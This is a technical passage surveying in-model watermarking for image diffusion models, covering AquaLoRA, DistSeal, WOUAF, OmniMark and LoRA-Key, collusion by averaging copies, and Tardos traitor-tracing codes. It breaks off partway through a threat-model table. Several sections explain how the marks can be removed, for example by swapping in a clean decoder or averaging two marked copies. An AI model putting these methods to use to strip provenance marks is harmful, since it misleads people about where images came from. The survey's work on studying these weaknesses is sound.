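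With open weights, a user can leave such a module out and recover exactly the original model, because the decoder is unchanged. Ci and colleagues attribute their sharp images to the unchanged decoder, but it also means that in a public release their watermark gives no more protection than the one Stable Diffusion added to its output images, which users could switch off.

### Using a different decoder

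A user can avoid Stable Signature's watermark by replacing the whole decoder, although there is no separate watermarking module to leave out. The image loss keeps the marked decoder's output close to the original's on the same latents, so the denoising network works equally well with either. The network also works with any other decoder built for those latents. The latents don't contain the message, so a compatible unmarked decoder produces images without it, and a stronger watermark or a better extractor would not change that.

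Replacement decoders for Stable Diffusion are in common use. Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders*, a page that accompanies two of them, describes them as a "drop-in replacement" for the existing decoder. In its test on 5,000 COCO photographs, they reconstructed images slightly more accurately than the original, with a PSNR of 23.8 and 24.5 decibels compared with 23.4. Feng and colleagues name two others, a popular community version called ClearVAE and one from OpenAI. Someone who switches decoders only to get better-looking pictures could therefore remove the message without knowing it was there.

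IMATAG, a watermarking company, has used Stable Signature to make marked decoders for Stability AI's SDXL-Turbo. Users can add one to their program with five lines of code. This is convenient for people who want their images to be traceable, but anyone else can leave those lines out and use the decoder that comes with the model.

Fernandez and colleagues point out that Alice doesn't have to distribute her original generator. If she trains her own encoder and decoder and publishes only the marked version, no clean replacement exists on the day of release. A user would have to train a clean decoder or fine-tune the marked one to remove the message. Fernandez and colleagues found it hard to remove the message by fine-tuning without damaging the images. In their own experiments, however, a clean decoder was already available because, as they state, their model used the same public encoder and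 decoder as open-source alternatives.

The separation between the two parts also helps the owner. Meta argued in 2023 that a decoder watermark survives the usual ways of customising a model. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on a few pictures of a particular subject, such as someone's dog. Textual Inversion learns a new "word" for the subject, and ControlNet adds control over features such as a figure's pose. None of them changes the decoder, so the pictures still contain the message. This makes it hard to accept Zhang and Zeng's complaint that decoder methods need burdensome retraining for every new community model, especially when fine-tuning the decoder takes a minute. Meta's argument holds only if people who customise the model keep its decoder, and only for models that have a separate decoder.

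Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the decoder when the owner expects frequent changes to the rest of the model, and marking the rest of the model when a clean decoder is already public. Stable Diffusion's clean decoder is public, so Feng and colleagues put their message in the denoising network.

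## How is a message trained into the denoising network?

Customised versions of Stable Diffusion, such as those made for one artist's style or a particular character, usually combine a retrained denoising network with a standard decoder. Feng and colleagues tried four other decoders with Stable Diffusion and found that the pictures hardly changed, with DreamSim distances of only 0.013 to 0.033. Replacing the denoising network, however, would remove the style or character that people downloaded the model for, so a message in this network is harder to avoid than one in the decoder.

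Like any in-model watermark, this one requires that no unmarked copy of the network be in circulation. Someone who has just made a customised model can ensure this by publishing only a marked version.

The denoising network is also harder to train than the decoder. Stable Signature's decoder runs once per image, so the training program can read the message from the image and adjust the decoder directly. The denoising network runs tens of times to produce an image, and tracing an error back through every run would take a lot of memory and computation. Feng and colleagues' AquaLoRA avoids this by turning the message into a change in the latent that the network can learn one step at a time.

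### From message to latent offset

AquaLoRA begins with two new networks, a message encoder and an extractor. The message encoder turns a 48-bit message m into an offset Δz_m, an array of the same shape as Stable Diffusion's latent. Adding the offset to the latent of an ordinary image x and decoding the sum gives a marked image:

x_w = D(E(x) + Δz_m),

where E and D are the model's own encoder and decoder. The extractor then learns to read m from x_w. The offset depends only on the message, so a bicycle and a portrait with the same message get exactly the same offset.

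Feng and colleagues give two reasons for this design. A watermark in the pixels often disappears when the encoder compresses the image, so the denoising network can't learn it. Earlier research also found that a generator learns a watermark more easily when it is the same in every training image.

During training, the program edits the marked images with JPEG compression, blur, noise, colour changes and moderate crops. One loss term measures errors in the message. A second, LPIPS, is a learned measure of how different two images look, and a third penalises the single patch that the watermark changes most. The third term raised PSNR only from 29.5 to 29.9 decibels, but PSNR depends on an average over all pixels, which is barely affected by the small, conspicuous blemishes this term is meant to remove. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AuthenLoRA*, still saw strongly coloured patches with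 these losses, and added a penalty for saturated colours in the affected range of hues.

The two networks also need to start training on an easier task. At first, the decoder receives only the offset, without a photograph, and the extractor reads the message from the resulting pattern. The program adds photographs once the message loss has fallen below 0.1. Without this first stage, the loss hardly decreased.

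### A LoRA with adjustable bits

The next stage trains a LoRA that makes the denoising network produce the offset by itself. An ordinary LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. AquaLoRA puts a third matrix, S, between them:

ΔW = A × S × B.

S is diagonal, so it only multiplies each of the LoRA's r internal channels by its own factor. The message determines these factors:

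S = diag(1 + (1/√l) Σ f_i(b_i)), summed over the l bits of the message.

Here f_i(b_i) is I_i, a learned list of r numbers, if bit i is 1, and a list of zeros if bit i is 0. Suppose a LoRA has three channels and carries two bits, with I₁ = (1, 0, −1) and I₂ = (0, 1, 0). The message 00 gives the factors (1, 1, 1), as in an ordinary LoRA. The message 10 gives (1.71, 1, 0.29), and 11 gives (1.71, 1.71, 0.29).

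The program draws random messages throughout training, so A, B and the 48 lists learn to work together for any message. To mark a model with a new message, the owner calculates S, multiplies the three matrices and adds the result to the weights:

W_marked = W + αΔW.

Feng and colleagues set α, which controls the strength of the watermark, to 1.05. This step involves no training, and the published model contains only the sum.

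Bit accuracy on unedited images rose with the number of channels in the LoRA, from 92.2% with 128 channels to 95.8% with the default of 320 and 96.3% with 512. Starting the lists I_i at right angles to one another, so that they overlap as little as possible, added 0.8 percentage points over a random start.

The choice of layers that the LoRA changes also matters. AquaLoRA adapts both the transformer and convolutional blocks. Shi and colleagues, who reuse the A × S × B design for style adapters, found that adapting only the transformer blocks made the message slow to learn. They suggest that the convolutional blocks respond more to texture, where most of the watermark is.

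### Keeping the model's own pictures

The training images could teach the network much more than the offset. In ordinary diffusion training, the program would add the offset to a latent z, mix in noise ε, and train the network to predict that noise:

‖ε_θ(z_t′, t, y) − ε‖², where z_t′ = √ᾱ_t (z + Δz_m) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the share of noise increases. Training this way makes the model's outputs more like the training images in subject and style, which would spoil a customised model.

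Feng and colleagues therefore change the target. They give the original network the same latent and the same noise without the offset, z_t = √ᾱ_t z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, and train the marked network to match its prediction:

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t′, t, y) − ε_orig(z_t, t, y)‖².

They call this prior-preserving fine-tuning, because the target comes from what the model already does and not from the training images.

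It may seem odd that the two networks should predict the same noise when only one is supposed to produce a watermark. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, a later method built on the same recipe, set out the algebra. Each network's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent, found by subtracting the predicted noise from the input. The two estimates differ by

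ẑ_marked − ẑ_orig = Δz_m − √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) × (ε_θ − ε_orig).

If the noise predictions agree, the last term is zero and the estimates differ by exactly the offset. The marked network has learned to keep the offset as part of the image rather than remove it as noise.

When a user generates a picture, the starting noise doesn't contain the offset, so the network has to add it. By the same algebra, a perfectly trained network would act as if it subtracted a scaled copy of the offset from its input, ran the original network on the result, and added the offset back to the estimate of the finished latent. Starting from ordinary noise, it would produce a picture that the original model could have made from slightly different noise, plus the offset.

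In an ablation, Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training over 30 passes through the data. Bit accuracy was 48.1% with ordinary training, which is no better than guessing, and 95.8% with the prior-preserving loss. Ordinary training also changed the pictures more, with a DreamSim distance of 0.330 compared with 0.201. Its loss was about a hundred times larger, and they think most of it went into learning the training images instead of the watermark. The result shows that the prior-preserving loss is far more efficient, but it doesn't rule out ordinary training. Accuracy with ordinary training was still slowly improving, and DistSeal later used the method successfully.

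One complication is guidance, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At each step, the program runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. AquaLoRA's bit accuracy fell from 96.6% at a guidance scale of 5 to 94.6% at 10. *AngelFingerprint* (Kung, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) trains the marked model to match the original's predictions both with and without the prompt. If both match, the two models agree at every guidance scale. Matching only the combined prediction would guarantee agreement at just one scale.

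### AquaLoRA's results

Feng and colleagues tested AquaLoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 48-bit messages. Bit accuracy was 95.8% on unedited images and averaged 91.9% over seven kinds of edit. The table also gives the share of images detected at a false positive rate of one in a million, along with Stable Signature's results from the same test. The last two rows are for images that an unmarked diffusion model partly regenerated.

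| Edit | AquaLoRA, bit accuracy | AquaLoRA, images detected | Stable Signature, images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 93.4% | 94% | 98% |
| Crop to 80%, then resize | 91.4% | 92% | 99% |
| Blur | 95.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Noise | 93.0% | 96% | 35% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 94.9% | 99.8% | 83% |
| Regeneration, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.6% | 78% | 0.2% |
| Regeneration, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 86.8% | 75% | 0% |

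AquaLoRA's watermark survives noise and regeneration much better than Stable Signature's, probably because it begins as a change in the latent, which a regenerating model also works on. Stable Signature's watermark survives crops and colour changes better. The crops here are mild compared with those Fernandez and colleagues used, which kept only a tenth of the picture.

Other groups found similar accuracy on unedited images. Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 95.8% for AquaLoRA before edits and 89.8% after them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) measured 96.4% in *An Efficient Watermarking Method for Latent Diffusion Models via Low-Rank Adaptation*.

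The detection rates assume that the extractor reads random bits from unmarked images. Shi and colleagues argue in *AuthenLoRA* that earlier methods produce too many false positives, and they train their extractor to return all zeros for an unmarked image. If the extractor does this reliably, an unmarked image will almost never match a random message closely enough to be flagged. The owner must then avoid messages that are mostly zeros, because every unmarked image would match them.

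AquaLoRA's watermark changes what the pictures show more than how realistic they look. FID, measured against real photographs, rose only from 24.3 to 24.9. But the DreamSim distance from the original model's pictures was 0.201, compared with 0.018 for Stable Signature and 0.301 for Tree-Ring, which changes the starting noise. Feng and colleagues attribute this change to small differences that grow over the denoising steps. With the same prompt and starting noise, the watermarked model would produce a similar layout with different details, which matters little to someone who has never seen the unmarked version.

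### Customised models and other decoders

AquaLoRA was designed for customised models, so the most relevant test used 25 of them from Civitai, a site for sharing such models. They covered anime, photorealistic and 3D-cartoon styles, as well as particular people and animals. When Feng and colleagues merged the same watermark LoRA into all 25, average bit accuracy was 93.6%. Fine-tuning a version of the LoRA for each broad type of model raised the average to 94.8%. The maker of a new anime model could therefore use an existing anime version without training one. Bit accuracy also stayed above 92% when users added another style or character LoRA.

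Replacing the decoder barely changed bit accuracy, which was 95.8% with the original, 95.9% with Stability AI's improved decoder, 95.8% with ClearVAE and 95.3% with OpenAI's decoder. Any decoder built for these latents turns the offset into pixels along with the rest of the picture. Accuracy also stayed at about 95% or higher when the denoising algorithm was changed or run for 15 to 100 steps.

### AquaLoRA's limits

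Feng and colleagues acknowledge that AquaLoRA has difficulty with rotation and strong cropping. They trace this to the first stage, which trains the message encoder and extractor. The edits simulated in that stage include no rotation, and the crops keep at least half of the picture's width and height. Better first-stage training might help without changing the LoRA's design.

Larger images are also a problem, because the network learns the offset at 512 by 512 pixels. Feng and colleagues noticed that the pattern stays almost the same near the four corners of larger images. They therefore trained on images with a quarter of the pattern in each corner, and later fine-tuned the extractor on images of different sizes. With these changes, bit accuracy was 92.8% at 512 by 512 pixels and 86.0% at 768 by 768. The larger images had an average of 6.7 wrong bits, close to the limit of seven for detection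 with one message.

The method doesn't adequately handle inpainting, outpainting (extending a picture beyond its edges) or other editing. This is a serious gap for tracing misuse, since an edited photograph can be more misleading than one generated from scratch.

Longer messages are possible but have lower bit accuracy. With 512 channels, bit accuracy after edits was 88.4% for 64 bits and 83.5% for 100 bits. The owner would not necessarily detect fewer images with 100 bits, because a longer message can be detected with a larger share of its bits wrong.

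Because every picture has the same offset, someone with many marked images could try to estimate it. Feng and colleagues argue that this would also take many comparable unmarked images, which are hard to get, and they suggest changing the pattern regularly.

### Editing with a newer model

Later methods keep AquaLoRA's two stages. For example, *LoRA-Key* (2026) first learns a 48-bit change to the latent and then trains a LoRA with 64 channels to produce it. Most of this work uses early versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net.

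Kung and colleagues marked Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising network is a transformer, for editing pictures from written instructions. When they applied AquaLoRA's framework directly, training failed and the edits looked visibly worse. Their task was also harder because each picture had to contain a 768-number encoding of its own editing instruction instead of one fixed message. The failure therefore doesn't rule out training a 48-bit message into this kind of network.

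Training worked when it combined matching the original model's predictions with a filter that passes only the middle range of image frequencies to the extractor. Low frequencies contain most of the visible content, from which the extractor could guess the instruction without reading any watermark, and compression tends to destroy high frequencies. With the filter, the extractor picked the correct instruction out of 200 for 86% of edited pictures, compared with 60.5% without it. With the watermark switched off, it never picked the correct one. Resizing remained a weakness because it shifts the frequencies.

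### DistSeal: learning from a latent watermarker

In January 2026, Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta introduced DistSeal, which can put a message in either the denoising network or the decoder. It first trains a separate latent watermarker, W, with an extractor. Given a latent z and a 64-bit message m, the watermarker produces

z_w = z + γW(z, m),

where γ sets the strength. Unlike AquaLoRA's offset, W(z, m) depends on the picture as well as the message. One loss term measures errors in reading the message from edited images. The other rewards marked images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones.

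Adapting the watermark to the picture made it more robust. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same architecture to produce a watermark that did not depend on the picture, average bit accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.8%. For images that had been JPEG-compressed, cropped and darkened, it fell from 84.3% to 73.9%. Image quality was about the same.

The next stage is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the effect of another. Rebuffi and colleagues distil the watermarker into the denoising network by resuming the network's original training for 100,000 steps, but replacing every latent z with its marked version z_w. All the marked latents contain the same message. The network learns to generate marked latents itself, so the separate watermarker is no longer necessary.

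This kind of training failed in AquaLoRA's ablation. DistSeal trained its network on only one message, updated all of the network's weights instead of a LoRA, and used over three times as many training steps. Any of these differences might explain why it succeeded.

To put the message in the decoder, they minimise

L = L_rec(D_orig(z_w), D(z)) + λ_w L_w(Ext(D(z)), m).

The first term trains the new decoder D to turn an unmarked latent into the image that the original decoder would make from the marked latent. The second term measures how well the extractor, Ext, recovers the message from D's output.

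The table gives bit accuracy and FID for 50,000 generated images per method.

| Where the watermark is | Unedited | Combined edit | Average over edits | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | – | 10.66 |
| Separate latent watermarker | 99.8% | 84.3% | 95.2% | 11.42 |
| Denoising network | 99.5% | 83.4% | 94.8% | 10.90 |
| Decoder, reconstruction only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 94.4% | 11.34 |
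| Decoder, reconstruction and message loss | 99.99% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.48 |

The denoising network reproduced the watermarker's effect almost completely, so a network can evidently learn a watermark that varies from picture to picture. This weakens one of the reasons for AquaLoRA's fixed offset.

The decoder was more accurate than the denoising network (96.8% compared with 94.8%), but this seems to come from the message loss rather than the decoder itself. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the denoising network only on latents, without a message loss. When the decoder was also trained without one, it did slightly worse than the denoising network.

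The denoising network's FID is also lower than the decoder's (10.90 compared with 11.48), which leaves room for a stronger watermark. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the network's average bit accuracy to 96.1%, with 88.8% after the combined edit and an FID of 11.09. That accuracy is close to the decoder's, and the FID is still lower. A stronger watermarker might have helped the decoder too, so the table doesn't establish a fixed trade-off between accuracy in the decoder and image quality in the denoising network.

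All of these results come from a diffusion model that takes an ImageNet category, such as a dog breed, as input and cannot follow a written prompt. AquaLoRA's results are therefore still the more direct evidence for text-to-image models, even though its tests used an older model.

### Why a pixel watermark is hard to distil

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried to distil a pixel watermarker into the decoder. As a separate program, it was better than the latent one, with 97.8% average bit accuracy and much fainter changes. But when they trained the decoder only to reproduce its marked images, the decoder learned to reproduce the pictures without the watermark, and bit accuracy was 51.4%, about what guessing would give.

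They suggest that the pixel watermark is too finely detailed for the decoder to reproduce with its limited capacity. The latent watermark is easier to learn because the original decoder made the target image from a slightly different latent, so the new decoder only has to imitate a change that this kind of network can already produce.

Adding a strong message loss raised average accuracy to 93.0% but made image quality much worse, increasing FID to 17.1. Accuracy after the combined edit was still only 65.7%, compared with 97.3% for the original pixel watermarker.

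The problem affects only some pixel watermarks. In the same decoder, TrustMark reached 82.2% average bit accuracy with reconstruction alone, compared with 87.3% as a separate program. Two other pixel methods also transferred well, but a third failed at 50.5%. Transfer probably depends on whether the decoder can produce the watermark's pattern, which is more likely, though not guaranteed, when the watermark starts in the latent.

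The denoising network trains on latents, not pixels, so the watermark must be in the latents. A watermarker that changes only the finished image gives the network no watermark to learn.

### Denoising network or decoder?

Rebuffi and colleagues compare the two placements on several points:

| | Denoising network | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Resume ordinary training on marked latents | Balance the message loss against image quality |
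| Image quality | Same as or better than with the separate watermarker | Higher FID, and some decoders blur if the losses are badly balanced |
| If a user replaces the decoder | The message remains | The message disappears |
| If a user fine-tunes the denoising network | The message can fade | The message is unaffected |
| Extra computation per image | None | None |

Their own test of replacing the decoder used an autoregressive model, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens. With two alternative decoders, bit accuracy on unedited images rose from 94.9% to about 96%. For diffusion models, the evidence comes from AquaLoRA's tests with three other decoders.

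The best place for the message therefore depends mainly on whether a clean decoder is already public. If the denoising network and the decoder are both new, the decoder is the better choice.

Training time may also affect the choice. Lin and colleagues found that AquaLoRA, with 135.7 million trainable parameters, took 665 minutes to reach its best accuracy. Stable Signature had 49.5 million and took about 17 minutes to reach 99%. Their own method, a small LoRA in the decoder, had fewer than 80,000 and took about one minute. They assume that users can reach the model only through an online service and so cannot replace the decoder.

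Training the decoder is faster for a single message, but AquaLoRA trains once for all 48-bit messages, while Stable Signature and the small decoder LoRA train again for each one. At the measured speeds, AquaLoRA would take less total time than Stable Signature after about 40 messages, and less than the small decoder LoRA after about 600. DistSeal lacks this advantage when there are many recipients, because each new message in the denoising network would take another 100,000 training steps.

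## How can each recipient get a different message, and what if recipients combine their copies?

To identify recipients, a distributor must give each one a copy of the model that carries a different message. Stable Signature takes about a minute to mark each copy, so one graphics processor would need 69 days to mark 100,000 copies and almost two years to mark a million. A distributor who wants to mark each copy while the user waits for the download needs a faster method. AquaLoRA can mark the denoising network this quickly, using a matrix calculated from the message. Other methods can do the same for the decoder.

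### Calculating a decoder from a message

*WOUAF* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023) is designed for a distributor that hosts models, such as Hugging Face. When a user asks for a model, the distributor draws a random message, makes a decoder that embeds it, and records which user received that message.

WOUAF makes the copy by rescaling weights. A small network turns the message φ into a list of numbers, and an extra layer for each part of the decoder turns that list into one factor, u_j, for each output channel j. The marked weights are

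W^φ_{i,j,k} = u_j × W_{i,j,k},

where i is the input channel and k the position within the layer's small grid of weights. If u_3 is 1.02, for example, all the weights that feed channel 3 grow by 2%.

The program draws a new random message at every training step and trains the decoder, the scaling networks and the extractor together. As in Stable Signature, it balances a message loss against an image loss. The distributor trains only once, for 50,000 steps, and can then make each new copy in less than a second.

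With 32-bit messages, bit accuracy on unedited images was 99%, and FID was about the same as for the unmarked model (24.4 versus 24.5). With 128 bits, accuracy was 97%. Kim and colleagues also tried rescaling the denoising network along with the decoder, but accuracy was at most 89% and FID rose to 63.5.

The claim that 32 bits can support more than four billion users assumes that every possible message is assigned to someone. To keep the overall false positive rate below one in a million, the distributor could serve only about 4,300 recipients, and all 32 bits would have to match. With 128 bits and 100,000 recipients, the distributor could identify an image's source under the same limit even if 26 bits were wrong.

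Kim and colleagues tested a database of a million 32-bit messages, with a threshold of 30 matching bits, and none of several thousand unmarked images matched any message. This is surprising, because if the extractor's output bits were coin tosses, about 12% of unmarked images would match at least one message. Perhaps the extractor returns similar bits for many unmarked images, and no message in the database happened to resemble those bits. A recipient whose message did resemble them would be falsely accused repeatedly.

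*OmniMark* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) embeds 48 bits in a similar way but adjusts the weights along more dimensions. During training, it replaces each of nine convolution layers in the decoder with four parallel versions. Small networks turn the message into multipliers for the four versions, the output channels, the input channels and the positions within each grid of weights. Convolution is linear, so a single layer whose weights are the weighted sum of the four versions gives the same output. The developer calculates this sum in under a tenth of a second and ships a decoder with no extra parts.

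OmniMark's bit accuracy on unedited images averaged 99.7% over three datasets, compared with 99.2% for Stable Signature. Most of this accuracy seems to come from scaling the channels, as WOUAF does. Using only the multipliers for the output channels gave 99.1%. Using only the multipliers for the four parallel versions gave 61.5%, probably because four numbers per layer are too few to represent 48 bits.

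A recipient of either model gets only the finished weights. The distributor keeps the networks that turn messages into weights, so the recipient can't just enter a different message. Repeating the training doesn't help either. When Kim and colleagues trained a second version of WOUAF with the same data and design but a different random seed, the original extractor read its messages with 50% to 51% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

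Both groups tested their methods on Stable Diffusion 2, though, so a recipient could simply switch to that model's public clean decoder.

### One message per creator

*LoRA-Key* is for people who publish LoRAs for particular styles or characters. A creator trains one watermark LoRA with a 48-bit message and adds it to every LoRA they publish:

W_published = W + αΔW_style + γΔW_watermark,

where α and γ set the strength of each part.

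The watermark LoRA has to work with style LoRAs that it never met in training, so *LoRA-Key* tries to keep it from affecting a picture's content. At each training step, the program calculates two gradients, which are directions in which to change the weights. One, g_wm, would improve the watermark, and the other, g_sem, would bring the picture's content closer to the training image. The program then moves along

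g = g_wm − (⟨g_wm, g_sem⟩ / ‖g_sem‖²) × g_sem,

which is the watermark gradient without its component along the content gradient. If g_wm is (3, 1) and g_sem is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). A small step in this direction improves the watermark and leaves the content almost unchanged.

Bit accuracy was 98.2% with LoRAs for particular subjects and almost 100% with style LoRAs. It averaged 96.1% over six LoRAs from sites such as Civitai. Training took 4.8 hours, and each new LoRA then took about two minutes to mark. Marking ten LoRAs took 5.1 hours in total, compared with 154 hours for AuthenLoRA, which trains the message into each one separately.

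Everyone who downloads a LoRA gets the same message, so the message identifies the creator, not the downloader. Giving each downloader a different message would mean training a new watermark LoRA for each one, which is far slower than Stable Signature. The creator also has to merge the watermark LoRA with their own LoRA before publishing, so that nobody can leave out the watermark. The downloader then has the weights but not the message or the extractor.

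### A message in the prompt

In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi and colleagues describe a model that takes the message from the prompt, designed for hosted services. The user types an ordinary description, and the service adds a trigger word and twelve special words that spell out the user's 48-bit identifier, four bits per word. The model learns 17 new words, one for each of the 16 possible four-bit groups plus the trigger. Training adjusts both a LoRA in the denoising network and the text encoder's representations of these words.

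Shi and colleagues also tried dividing the 48 bits differently. Four words of 12 bits each gave a bit accuracy of only 49.5%, because the vocabulary then has 4,096 words and each appears too rarely in training for the model to learn it. Using 48 words of one bit each gave 93.4%, but the long string of extra words changed the pictures more. Twelve words of four bits each gave the highest accuracy, 98.3%.

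The complete system had 97.9% bit accuracy on unedited images and detected 99% of them at a false positive rate of one in a million. After edits, it detected 82%. Its images differed much more from the original model's than Stable Signature's did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.319 compared with 0.049.

Anyone who had this model's weights and knew the special words could choose any message, including another user's identifier. Shi and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through the service, which writes the final prompt. The service would also have to block the special words in users' input.

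| Method | Message | Bit accuracy, unedited | Time to prepare a new message | What someone with the weights would need to choose another message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOUAF | 32 bits (up to 128 tested) | 99% (97% at 128 bits) | Under 1 second | The distributor's private networks |
| OmniMark | 48 bits | 99.7% | Under 0.1 seconds | The developer's private networks |
| LoRA-Key | 48 bits | 98% to almost 100% | 4.8 hours | The creator's private networks |
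| Prompt words | 48 bits | 97.9% | None | A different prompt |

### Averaging two copies

Recipients who can't choose a new message may still be able to scramble the ones they have. Fernandez and colleagues averaged the weights of two Stable Signature decoders with different messages and read the message from the resulting images. The extractor still returned the bits that the two messages shared, but its output was random for the bits that differed.

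Suppose recipients A and B have 8-bit messages:

| | Message |
|---|---|
| Recipient A | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Recipient B | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Averaged model | 1 ? 1 ? 0 ? 1 ? |
| One possible reading | 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |

This reading matches each colluder's message on six of the eight bits. If recipient C, who wasn't involved, had the message 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0, the reading would match C's message on seven, and Alice would accuse C if she chose the recipient with the closest message.

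With 48 bits, such a close accidental match is unlikely, but Alice can rarely identify the colluders either. Two random messages agree on about 24 bits, and random outputs match each colluder on about half of the other 24, so each colluder matches about 36 bits in total. The threshold for 100,000 recipients is 46 matching bits. If the random outputs behave like coin tosses, an image would reach that threshold for a given colluder only about once in 7,000 tries.

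Other methods have the same weakness. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 pairs of copies for each of several methods. About 75% of the extracted bits matched each colluder's message for Stable Signature, 76% for WOUAF and 71% for AquaLoRA. Even at a lenient false positive rate of one in 10,000, only 41% to 47% of images passed the test for a colluder's message. Image quality hardly changed for Stable Signature and WOUAF, while AquaLoRA's FID rose by about three points.

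Alice would do better with many images from the same averaged model. The bits on which the copies agree should be the same in nearly every image, while the others vary, so she could identify the 24 or so shared bits. A random message has only about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching 24 given bits, so the two colluders would probably be the only recipients out of 100,000 whose messages match. But she would have to know that the images came from one model and that the colluders had only averaged their weights.

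### How Tardos codes name a colluder

Researchers were studying this problem long before image generators existed, for films and other media that distributors mark differently for each customer. The field is called traitor tracing, and much of it relies on the marking assumption. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) defines this as the assumption that colluders can change a bit only where their messages differ. If they all have a 1 in a position, the combined copy must also have a 1 there.

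Fernandez and colleagues were surprised that Stable Signature satisfied this assumption, because they hadn't designed it to. An owner could therefore, in principle, replace random messages with a code built for tracing.

Gábor Tardos introduced the best-known codes of this kind in 2003. In the version that Laarhoven and de Weger analyse, the distributor draws a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, for each position in the message. Each recipient then gets a 1 at that position with probability p and a 0 otherwise. If p is 0.1, about a tenth of recipients have a 1 there.

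When a suspicious copy turns up, the distributor gives every recipient a score for each position:

| | Copy has 1 | Copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient has 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) | −√((1 − p)/p) |
| Recipient has 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) | +√(p/(1 − p)) |

Rare matches therefore count the most. With p = 0.1, a recipient gets 3 points for sharing a 1 with the copy and a third of a point for sharing a 0. The distributor adds up each recipient's scores over all positions and accuses everyone whose total is above a threshold Z.

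An innocent recipient's message is independent of the colluders' choices, so the gains and losses in their score cancel on average. For example, if the copy has a 1 where p is 0.1, the expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders' scores don't cancel, because the marking assumption forces them to keep every bit they share. Over a long code, their combined score rises by about 2/π per position, however they choose the other bits. They can shift points from one colluder to another, but at least one of them must have the average score or more. The code therefore guarantees, with high probability, that at least one colluder is identified, but not that all of them are.

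### How long the code has to be

A rough calculation shows how the length depends on the number of colluders, c. Over ℓ positions, an innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of √ℓ. With n recipients and a chance ε of accusing anyone innocent, the threshold has to be about √(2ℓ ln(n/ε)). At least one of the colluders scores 2ℓ/(πc) or more. For that score to reach the threshold, the length has to be

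ℓ = (π²/2) × c² × ln(n/ε) ≈ 4.93 × c² × ln(n/ε).

Twice as many colluders therefore require a code four times as long, while adding recipients makes little difference. Laarhoven and de Weger prove that this length is enough for very large groups of colluders. Small groups need a larger constant in their proof. For a million recipients, a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone innocent and an even chance of catching a colluder, they give a constant of 10.89. This results in the following lengths:

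| Colluders | Sufficient length | Compared with 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 900 bits | 14 times |
| 3 | About 2,000 bits | 32 times |
| 5 | About 5,600 bits | 88 times |
| 10 | About 22,600 bits | 353 times |

The 48 to 64 bits in most in-model watermarks are far too few, even for two colluders. Laarhoven and de Weger note that their proof uses loose bounds, so somewhat shorter codes may work. But according to *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011), Tardos proved that the length must grow with the square of the number of colluders. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) states that for large groups, no code can have a constant below 2. If that limit held for ten colluders, a code would still need about 4,100 bits.

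These lengths also assume that the extractor reads every shared bit correctly. JPEG compression and cropping flip some of those bits, so a real image would need a longer code. More images can help correct these errors, but they don't lengthen the code, because every image contains the same message.

*Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (2023) suggests using some of a 128-bit message for error correction or traitor tracing, since 128 bits allow 3.4 × 10³⁸ different messages. But 128 bits are too few to trace two colluders with the proven code, which needs about 900 positions regardless of how many messages go unused. ChunkySeal's 1,024 bits would be enough only if compression left them intact.

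Laarhoven and de Weger count each marked copy as a separate user, so one person who downloads a model from two accounts counts as two colluders. A distributor that gives copies to anyone with an email address can't assume that the number of colluders will stay small.

### Copies that stop working when averaged

An owner can try to make colluders' combined model useless instead of tracing them. Fei and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the decoder that embeds a 48-bit message, then rearrange its weights differently for each recipient. Suppose one copy multiplies a channel by 2 and later by 3, while another multiplies it by −2 and later by −3. Both copies multiply it by 6 overall, but averaging their weights makes each factor zero, which sets the channel to zero. The full method also shuffles and rescales channels.

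Averaging two copies gave an FID of 23.6 without this protection, about the same as the original model, and 79.5 with it. The extracted bits still matched each colluder only about 75% of the time, so the method makes the averaged model much worse but does not identify who made it. Fei and colleagues present this as the first such defence for image generators, but *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) had already reported that quality dropped sharply when two users averaged their copies.

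Rearranging the weights protects only against colluders who combine weights. If they combine their images instead, each model runs normally and the rearrangement has no effect. Fernandez and colleagues found that in this case, too, the bits shared by the colluders' messages survived and the others became random.

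## What must an in-model watermark withstand, and from whom?

Colluders need several marked copies of a model. Most people who could remove or misuse a message have less access than that, and many mean no harm. Someone who crops a picture for a website or runs a compressed model on a laptop could erase a message without knowing it was there.

A threat model sets out an attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), an account of Google's output-side watermark. For an in-model watermark, much of this depends on what the person has:

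| What the person has | Aim | What counts as success | What would make it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marked image | Remove the message, or forge it in another picture | The image fails the detection test, or the other picture passes it | The picture is too damaged to use |
| An image and the extractor | The same, with a way to check the result | The same | The same |
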